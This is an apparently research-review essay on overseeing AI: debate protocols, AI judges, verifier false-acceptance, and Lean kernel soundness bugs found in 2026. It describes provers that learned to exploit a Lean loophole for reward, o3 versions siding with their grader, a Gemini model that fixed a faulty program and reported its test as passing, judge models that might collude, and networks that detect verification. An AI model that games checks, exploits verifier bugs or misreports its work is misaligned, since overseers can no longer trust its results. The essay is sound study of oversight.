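In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater may need exponentially more computing power than any real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that an honest debater can follow with realistic resources, even if the dishonest one has unlimited power. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation, including the answers people would give to any questions of judgement. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps. The number of questions people must answer stays constant however large T is.

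This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. In another protocol, Alice gives probabilities to account for random variation in people's answers. In the paper's example, she reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a serious flaw in one study. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them find the flaw.

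The theorem for this protocol guarantees that the judge accepts a correct claim at least 60% of the time when Alice is honest, and a wrong claim at most 40% of the time when Bob is honest. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap. The chance that a wrong claim wins the majority falls to at most about 2% with 101 independent debates, and to about three in a million with 501.

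The theorem assumes a limit on how sensitive the conclusion is to human answers. If the probability of each answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion must change by at most Kδ, for some fixed K. The number of human answers needed grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol, it is about 20 million even for K = 1, although the team's formal proof in Lean uses different constants. The theorem shows that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but not that collecting so many answers is practical.

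The most important premise is the definition of a correct claim as one that the computation would reach using the judge's own answers. The theorem therefore shows that a short debate gives the result that a very long human review would have given. If most people miss a certain kind of flaw in studies, the honest debater has to predict that they will miss it. Repeating the question removes the randomness in their answers but confirms the shared mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recognise this and leave open whether debate can work when the human answers are wrong on some set of questions.

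Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give a partial answer for a different protocol with only one prover. They object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Their protocol instead requires that the conclusion stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. The verifier can then rely on spot checks. If more than 1% of 10,000 answers are false, 500 random checks have less than a 1% chance of missing them all. A blind spot that affects fewer than 1% of the answers does no harm either, because changing so few wouldn't change the conclusion.

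Many safety claims don't meet this condition. For example, "No run ever escapes the sandbox" becomes false if a single run escapes. Chen, Kalai and Xi also use a legal contract as an example, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues had pointed out that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost millions of dollars. Some such condition is unavoidable because earlier work proved that no single-prover protocol of this kind can work for every computation.

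### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument written out in steps that people can check can be too long for even a powerful AI system to produce, though a version that an AI could check may be short. The debaters then have to split a claim into parts and argue about one part at a time, as they did when counting primes, which a dishonest debater can exploit.

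Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after tests with human debaters and judges. *Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the report, says that a dishonest debater can often create an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The team had no solution at the time.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number N that is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that N is not prime. Alice claims that N is prime, divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor of N. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor N, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he guesses, he will probably choose a range where Alice is right, and even a perfect judge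 would then rule in her favour.

Their solution is a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the error:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They continue with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains points if she has correctly predicted the direction of Bob's errors, in proportion to their size.

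Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by at most 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from an error she can't locate herself.

The theorem uses a measure of how fragile an argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of coming out wrong. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, "most studies find that it works" has ρ = 4. A claim that needs all of 1,000 subclaims to be true has ρ = 1,000. For a debate with d levels of subclaims, the theorem has two parts:

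- Completeness: if Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect to score at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob.
- Soundness: for every Alice, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average score to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin.

Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. A further theorem is that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly if training reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy.

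Soundness doesn't require stability. Bob can defeat a correct but fragile argument by giving low probabilities, so the protocol is safe but of little use for claims that rest on such arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the rest. Three of the co-authors also found and corrected a mistake involving stability in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

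The soundness result shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it doesn't show that training will find him. His size also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round, and for ten subclaims this is about a billion. The guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one. In the last round, a person's judgement still counts as the truth, so the protocol removes obfuscation but not the judge's blind spots.

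### What a safety case assumes about its judge

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company would need to show before relying on debate. Its example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline data centre and might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. Training by debate is meant to get the agent's error rate below some ε, and continued training during use is meant to keep it there. Since people can't judge every debate, an AI model simulates their judgements.

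The sketch makes two assumptions about this judge:

- Human judgement has bounded systematic error relative to reality.
- The simulation has bounded systematic error relative to human judgement.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training. To support the assumption about people, a company could hold trial debates in mathematics, where it can check the answers. But the results might not apply to other subjects, people may have unknown biases, and it is unclear how low the systematic error has to be. The main worry about the simulation is that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and don't think current techniques can make the whole argument strong.

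A judge can also answer every question it sees correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion. If a debater uses a word in different senses in different parts of the argument, a judge who sees only the last small question won't notice. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* states the general requirement as "M(H) is safe", where H is the human answers and M is the full computation that the debate is meant to shorten. M can handle noise by querying H more often, but it has to be robust to systematic errors in some other way.

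The sketch allows some errors because it covers only low-stakes settings, in which a few bad actions can't cause a disaster. It treats every remaining error as the worst possible one. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and its error rate is 0.1%. If the errors are spread evenly, each run contains about ten bad actions, which is acceptable if sabotage needs 100. However, an average of 0.1% over 1,000 runs is also compatible with 999 perfect runs and one in which every action is bad. The company therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster, not just their average rate. The argument fails in settings where one bad action, such as a sandbox escape, is enough to cause a disaster.

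As a final check, Buhl and colleagues would hold several debates about the agent's research paper and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing six would be one in a million, but a false paper that fell into the judge's blind spot would pass every time.

### Measured error rates

AI judges had error rates far above one in a million in the experiments reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the human participants, 507 people in five experiments, correct their judgements, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from about 15% to 10%, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from about 15% to 21%, although that increase could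 be due to chance.

The experiments also used panels of judges. If three judges each had an independent error rate of 10%, a majority vote would be wrong about 3% of the time, but if they all made the same mistakes, it would be wrong 10% of the time. The post version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

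An error rate measured on one model may also fail to hold for a stronger one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 that compared ways of overseeing AI in four games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. The human judges in that work knew things the models didn't, which probably contributed to the good results, and people will lose this advantage as models improve.

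### Checking answers against each other

Measuring an error rate requires questions with known answers. When there are none, an overseer can still test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran such tests on chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions. They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 forecast sports records getting worse over time, which is impossible. An AI judge set bail for a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

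Such a contradiction proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, even if the model is much better at the task than any person, but it doesn't show which one. Consistency proves much less. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions have 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sets of answers, and all of them are consistent, but only one is entirely correct.

Collin Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search to use consistency to detect which statements a language model represents as true. The method turns each question into a pair of statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and records the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing each statement. It then searches for a rule that converts activations into probabilities, such that the two probabilities in each pair add up to 1 and one is close to 1. The researchers hoped such a rule would separate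 true statements from false ones.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that arbitrary features satisfy the same conditions. For example, a rule could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The probabilities would always add up to 1 and the rule would always be confident, but it would have nothing to do with the right answers. In experiments, they found that methods of this kind often picked out some other prominent feature of the activations instead of knowledge. They expect future methods to have similar trouble, for example in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would say.

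Consistency gives more assurance in a theory such as PA than in a language model. If PA proves that a run stays in the sandbox when it actually escapes, PA is inconsistent, but a language model can give the same false answer without contradicting any of its other answers. An overseer can check the model's answers by running the sandbox, but this exposes a false answer only if the overseer tries a run that escapes.

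## Do rare flaws stay rare when a capable system searches for them?

The risk from a rare flaw in a verifier depends on what produces the claims. A system that can make thousands of attempts, or work out where the verifier is weak, may get wrong claims accepted far more often than a 0.1% false-acceptance rate suggests. The same applies to a kernel with a single obscure bug, even though that sounds safer.

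### Many attempts

Let f be the false-acceptance rate for wrong attempts from some source. If N wrong attempts are independent, the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

If f = 0.001 and N = 10,000, the probability that at least one wrong attempt gets through is 1 − (0.999)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%, and on average ten do. Cutting f to one in a million lowers the probability to about 1%, but a million attempts raise it to 63%. A wrong attempt is unlikely to get through while N is far below 1/f, and almost certain to once N is far above it.

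Usually some attempts are right. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, and suppose the verifier accepts all of these. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

N doesn't appear in this formula, so drawing more attempts doesn't change the share. If f stays at 0.001 and p is 0.01, then out of 100,000 attempts the verifier accepts 1,000 correct ones and 99 wrong ones, so about 91% of what it accepts is right. If p is instead 0.000001, as it might be for a very hard problem, then out of a billion attempts the verifier accepts 1,000 correct ones and about a million wrong ones, so only 0.1% of what it accepts is right. To bring that up to 99%, f would have to fall to about one in 100 million.

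For a false claim, p is zero, and every accepted attempt is wrong. This case matters most for safety. If some run escapes the sandbox, a consistent theory has no genuine proof that no run ever escapes. A system that keeps looking for such a proof can get an attempt accepted only through a flaw in the checker.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the success rate of a system that submits one accepted answer at random. This rate is the share of accepted answers that are right, multiplied by the probability that the verifier accepts at least one answer. With p = 0.01 and f = 0.001, the system succeeds about 61% of the time with 100 attempts and 91% with 1,000. Further attempts add almost nothing.

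Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in practice. They had language models write programs for two sets of coding problems until one passed the standard tests, then ran the accepted programs on a much larger set of hidden tests. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them to integers. It passed because the standard tests contained only integers. For some of the weaker models, so many accepted programs were wrong that no number of attempts could match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

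They also considered the harm a wrong program can do. When that harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this comparison, even with free computing. When the harm was large enough, it was best to make no attempts. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard problems, where p is small and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

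### Stronger models and fixed tests

As models improve, p rises, which should make accepted answers more trustworthy, but f can rise too. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, one of the two sets of coding problems. The standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtler.

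This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are more often wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, with those two false-acceptance rates. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model is more reliable overall, but the tests miss a much larger share of its mistakes.

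Recalibration may help verifiers that give scores, but not tests that only pass or fail, which have no passing score to adjust. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 reward models, which score answers, passed more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the passing score for each answering model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

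Adding judges helps only if it raises the ratio of correct to wrong acceptances. Iyengar compared a single AI verdict with a majority vote of nine verdicts, each from a judge picked at random from a panel of eight. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote cut wrong acceptances by a quarter. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it raised them from 50.7% to 53.4%, while correct acceptances rose by a smaller factor, from 93.1% to 95.5%. A third of the wrong mathematical answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, so the vote usually accepted those answers too.

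Wrong acceptances can also feed back into training, because developers often train the next version of a model on its accepted solutions. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that heavy sampling lets more false solutions to hard problems into the training data, even though the share of accepted solutions that are false stays the same for each problem. With p = 0.000001 and f = 0.001, ten attempts have only a 1% chance of producing an accepted solution, so the problem is usually left out of the data. With 10,000 attempts, the problem is almost always included with a solution that is almost always wrong.

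### Aiming at the flaw

Stroebl and colleagues classed proof checkers as verifiers without false acceptances, which is a good approximation for honest mistakes. A kernel with one bug can check billions of ordinary proofs without triggering it, so its measured false-acceptance rate may be zero. But anyone who finds the bug can write false proofs that the kernel accepts 100% of the time. Rerunning the check doesn't help, because a kernel makes no random choices and gives the same verdict each time.

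The formula for N independent attempts therefore underestimates how likely a searcher that learns is to find a flaw. For a kernel, the important quantity is the work needed to find a bug, which AI models greatly reduced in 2026. A researcher working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) had already shown in January that a bug in Lean's kernel could get a false proof past SafeVerify, a tool for rechecking submitted proofs. Many more Lean bugs came to light from July onwards.

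On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. For one kind of definition, the kernel left out a check that it made for others. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1, only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. The bug therefore didn't affect comparator, which runs the kernel in a separate process.

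### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug did get past comparator. The Collatz conjecture concerns a simple procedure: halve a number if it is even, and triple it and add one if it is odd. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1, whatever positive whole number you start with. Leonardo de Moura's postmortem, from which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, gives the sequence of events:

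1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it.
2. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug.
3. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

The kernel had failed to check some unused arguments of nested data types. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, does check them, so the false proof could work only if its data type went directly to the kernel.

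A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, also accepted the disproof, but because of a different bug. It made the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. The disproof exploited both bugs at once by taking an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted and putting it in a place that Lean's kernel didn't check.

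Kumar thinks the two discoveries came so close together by coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that the timing was so close because models strong enough to find this bug had just become available.

De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs. He added that users need current versions of both kernels. Lean4Lean would not have helped, because it contained the same bug, copied from the official kernel.

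### More bugs in August and September

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and for one possible further bug. Two of the five, including the one behind the Collatz disproof, could let a false proof pass comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), dated 14 September, lists three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three after using the company's internal models to look for bugs. One OpenAI agent used the first to produce two different false proofs.

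| Date of fixed release | Finder | What went wrong | Which checks still caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The kernel skipped a check for one kind of definition | Comparator |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | The kernel skipped some arguments of nested data types | Current nanoda, but not comparator with the official kernel alone, a week-old nanoda or Lean4Lean |
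| 14 September | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | The result of a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | Nanoda and Lean4Lean |
| 14 September | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | The kernel treated "cannot tell" as "no" | Probably Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
| 14 September | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | A counter used in managing memory could overflow | Kernels that don't run on Lean's own runtime system, such as nanoda |

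The comparison bug was in at least versions 4.28.0 to 4.33.0. In Lean's public test for it, *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, twelve checkers reject the false proof, including nanoda, Lean4Lean and the repaired official kernel, but two independent checkers, rpylean and nyaya, accept it.

The bug in the fourth row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a second checker, because nanoda accepted the same false proof as the official kernel. A user who followed the July advice and ran both would have had no warning. Lean4Lean would probably have rejected the proof, although it had missed the Collatz bug. Together, nanoda and Lean4Lean seem to catch every bug in the table, but neither catches all of them alone.

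All three September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they don't threaten a mathematician who writes a proof in good faith, but they matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted AI system. As precautions, the developers also made the kernel check the rules it generates for new data types, and they now require a newer version of an outside arithmetic library because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept false results.

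A soundness bug can turn up without anyone looking for it. Trail of Bits was trying out GPT-5.6 for code review when it came across the Lean flaw behind its false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

### Provers that learned to use a bug

The people who found these kernel bugs were mostly looking for them or testing tools that might find them. Nobody asked DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, to look for bugs. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward, and the reward depended on whether Lean accepted its proofs.

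The flaw was in Lean's interface, not its kernel. In versions before 4.20.0, a command that searches for useful theorems could leave a gap in a proof without triggering the usual warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) identifies at least three of the model's claimed proofs that passed this way.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) measured how often this happened when the 7-billion-parameter version of the model attempted 659 university competition problems. They used Lean to check which axioms each proof that appeared to pass depended on, and discarded any that relied on the placeholder for an unfinished proof. They compared plain sampling, in which the model writes complete proofs from scratch, with a tree search that first breaks each problem into steps.

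| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | Still solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With plain sampling, four times as many attempts added five apparent solutions, only one of them real. Tree search found more real proofs and more false ones. These are single runs, and Vamshi and Yang don't claim that tree search itself causes more cheating, but the numbers fit the earlier arithmetic. On problems that a model can rarely solve, even a rare way of cheating can account for a large share of its apparent successes.

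A reward makes a model more likely to exploit a bug, but the model still has to encounter the bug during training and be able to use it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward," but the audit's results are more mixed. Two other provers that also learned from a proof assistant's verdicts, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, produced no accepted proofs of this kind in any of the tests. DeepSeek's model produced none on two sets of physics problems, apparently because it lacked the physics knowledge to build a proof around the trick.

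Training may also make a model care more about the verdict itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to separate this from ordinary helpfulness, which is difficult because a model that wants to please its grader usually behaves like one that wants to help the user. If a model learns that its grader prefers a certain style of code and starts writing in that style, it might be pleasing the grader, or it might have concluded that users want the style too. To distinguish the two motives, the researchers trained the model on invented documents in which the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another, as described in the study's paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

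The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This doesn't show that the model would look for bugs in a kernel, since the experiment only gave it a choice between two preferences. But a model that works out what its grader will accept no longer makes mistakes at random, so a false-acceptance rate measured on random mistakes is a poor estimate of how often the grader would accept that model's wrong answers.

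### Did the checks fail or work?

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, see the bugs of 2026 as a failure of machine-checked proof. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a proof by reading, criticising and using it. Their new paper responds to OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, of which Lean had checked 162. They argue that so many unread proofs will hide flaws, and that a single false theorem in a shared library could make everything built on it worthless.

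They attribute the Collatz case to "shared architectural blind spots" in Lean and nanoda, but according to the postmortem, the two bugs were unrelated. The fourth row of the table, where both kernels accepted the same false proof with no known second bug, would have been a better example.

Their point about volume is also weaker for proofs than for human or AI judgements. Maintainers can recheck every stored proof whenever someone fixes a kernel bug, even in a library as large as Mathlib, so a false theorem shouldn't survive for long unless it relies on a bug that nobody has reported.

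Lean's developers can point out that the code was public, so outsiders could examine it, and that independent kernels caught most of the false proofs. The Collatz fix took an hour. Each fix also removes a flaw for everyone who installs it, whereas correcting a blind spot in an AI judge may require retraining the judge.

However, independent kernels protect much better against accidents than against a deliberate search. If two kernels each accept a random wrong proof with a probability of one in a million, and their errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, so both accept it with a probability of one in a trillion. Someone looking for bugs has to find one in each kernel and fit both into the same proof, so the work for each kernel roughly adds rather than multiplies. The Collatz disproof shows that fooling both kernels with one proof is feasible, at least while one of them is out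 of date.

The quick repairs also help mathematicians more than they help people who have to contain an AI system. A false theorem does little harm in mathematics if someone exposes it within a few days. But if the theorem was "no run ever escapes" and a company has already switched on its agents, exposing it then is too late. The Collatz disproof was public for three days before anyone reported the bug, and nobody knows how long the bug would have lasted if its finder had kept quiet. For irreversible decisions, what matters is whether a false proof could have passed on the day of the decision, and on several days in 2026 the recommended checks would have let one through. A company could reduce this risk by waiting before it acts on a proof, rechecking the proof with several unrelated kernels, or using a kernel with its own correctness proof, such as Candle.

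### What would settle it

The list of reported bugs can't show how many remain, because it leaves out any that a finder kept secret or a model used without anyone noticing. A more informative test would take one version of a kernel, change it only to fix the bugs that turn up, and record how much searching each new bug takes. The supply of bugs is probably running out if the best models need more and more time to find one, but not if each new generation of models quickly finds another batch, as happened between July and September.

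Researchers could also plant bugs in copies of two kernels and train a prover against them without mentioning the bugs. This would show whether a model finds the bugs through reward alone, and whether its developers notice. With less effort, companies that already train provers could use current versions of several kernels to recheck proofs they rewarded in the past. Any proof that now fails may have been falsely accepted during real training, though a few might fail because the newer kernels are stricter.

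In the second half of 2026, two people who work on formal methods made a public bet that covers part of this question. They bet $256 on whether an AI-generated Lean proof would deceive experts within a year. A proof counts as deceiving experts if it passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it, but they need at least 48 hours to discover that it exploits a bug or that its statement is subtly wrong.

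The bettor who expects this to happen argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that companies have strong financial reasons to use Lean for training. The other bettor agrees that more bugs will turn up and that models will exploit them, but doubts that models can hide the exploits from experts for two days. Comparator exports plain data, so programmers can examine it safely in many ways, and tricks that get past a kernel tend to fail elsewhere. For example, Lean immediately rejects the data type from the Collatz disproof when someone writes it as ordinary source code. This bettor worries most about a small trick buried in an enormous proof, since a model can easily write more code than anyone will read.

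Even a clear result might not show whether the checker is flawed. If the proof turns out to have a misleading statement, the bet succeeds without any flaw in the checker. If no such proof comes to light, the sceptic wins, even if a false proof appeared and nobody found the mistake.

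## Is the checker or the statement it checks the weaker link?

Agents can still escape a sandbox after a sound checker has accepted a valid proof that no run ever escapes, because the formal statement may define "escape" too narrowly or describe a machine that differs from the real one. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, considers a valid proof of the wrong property the central risk when AI writes proofs. If that is right, debates about soundness focus on the smaller problem.

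These two failures correspond to the last two of the safety argument's four conditions, which Kang and Kim call "questions of another kind". Someone could prove in a further theory that a checker is sound or that a theory is consistent. But no proof can establish that a definition matches an intention, or that a model matches a server, because one side of the comparison lies outside mathematics. Pure mathematics has only the problem with definitions, because its theorems don't depend on how anything is deployed.

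### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Formal statements can be wrong even in widely used benchmarks for AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five such benchmarks, all written in Lean. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced formal evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample or a proof that a theorem's assumptions contradict each other. The versions share many problems and some warnings are false alarms, so these figures aren't error rates.

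One problem concerned the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The formal version required that no smaller number be a period, but under its definition some smaller number always counted as a period. No sequence could meet the requirement, so the theorem had a trivial proof. Other defects came from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. With natural numbers, Lean defines both 2 − 3 and 2/0 as 0. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that an agent never exceeds its budget, and writes "limit − spent is never below zero". If both quantities are natural numbers, this is true however much the agent spends.

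Some defects in a statement make it false even though the intended claim is true, so it has no valid proof. In a safety argument, these defects are a nuisance but not a danger. Defects that make a statement easier to prove than it should be are dangerous, and a prover that learns from accepted proofs will tend to prove those statements first.

A statement can also become wrong when the software changes. Wang used OpenAI's Codex to extend the proof of CertiGC, a verified garbage collector (a program that reclaims memory another program no longer needs). The collector sorts objects by age, and the original proof assumed that no older object points to a younger one. The new version had to support programs that modify objects after creating them, which can produce such pointers. Codex proposed a weaker assumption, that the collector has a record of every such pointer, and Wang judged it to be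 the right one. Rocq accepted the main theorem, but a later audit found the old assumption still present in the part of the specification that connects the C code to the theorem. That assumption excludes the programs the new version was meant to support. Rocq did not flag it because Rocq checks only whether a proof establishes the theorem as stated.

The audit was feasible because theorem statements and definitions are much shorter than proofs. For this reason, Miranda (2026) recommends in *Asking the Right Question* that the verifier check the answer and a human check the question. This works only if the human sees the question the AI system actually answered. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (2026), a post by people who write formal proofs, gives an example from testing. They gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini corrected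 the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that it had passed.

A commenter on the post writes the top-level theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are "hopefully random". This is a sensible precaution because an AI system could deliberately introduce a mistake that gets its proof accepted, while a random mistake may not matter.

Engineers can also test a specification by writing down several runs that everyone agrees are escapes and proving that it forbids each one. If it allows any of them, its definition of an escape is too narrow. These tests cover only the escapes someone thought of.

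### Where verified software has failed

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. The developers had proved all three correct. The team found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected each system to its operating system and network, three in the specifications, and two in the verification tools.

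An experiment from April 2026 had a similar result. Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, attacked lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. He used fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of varied inputs in the hope of making it fail. Claude did the work, and Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that it wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but two faults outside it:

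- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs, could reserve too little memory. When a program requests an array of n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own use. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The program can then write far beyond the 23 bytes it received. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could trigger this, and the bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.
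- The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives trusted the size given in a file's header. A small file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part.

One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. This is useful, but it covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, and an attacker will send other files. The theorem alone would also allow a "compressor" that left all data unchanged, although lean-zip has further theorems about the compression format.

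The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came from a mismatch of the same kind inside the proof assistant. Trail of Bits found that Lean had two versions of a function for extracting part of a string, a logical definition and compiled code. For a one-byte piece at a very distant position, the definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty. The proof's extra axiom was in effect a false claim about a machine, namely that compiled code always agrees with the definitions. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report, but making the two versions agree took five days.

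Neural networks have this problem even when nobody adds an axiom. Many verifiers prove limits on a network's output by reasoning about exact real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result, so the order of operations matters. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. In 2025 Attila Szász and colleagues built networks that used such differences to detect where they were running and change their behaviour. Every verifier the team tested could be fooled this way.

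### A proof that reaches the hardware

One response is to prove theorems about something closer to the real machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) did this for xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They proved their theorem about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so a compiler bug can't undermine it. Their machine model includes the official formal description of RISC-V processors and covers interrupts, several cores running at once, and power failures.

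The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million, or roughly 240 per line of kernel code. AI agents wrote most of the proof under close human direction, and the project took 102 days. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed the kernel, as well as one in the RISC-V description and one in the tool that translates that description into Lean. A valid proof based on the faulty description could still have been wrong about real processors.

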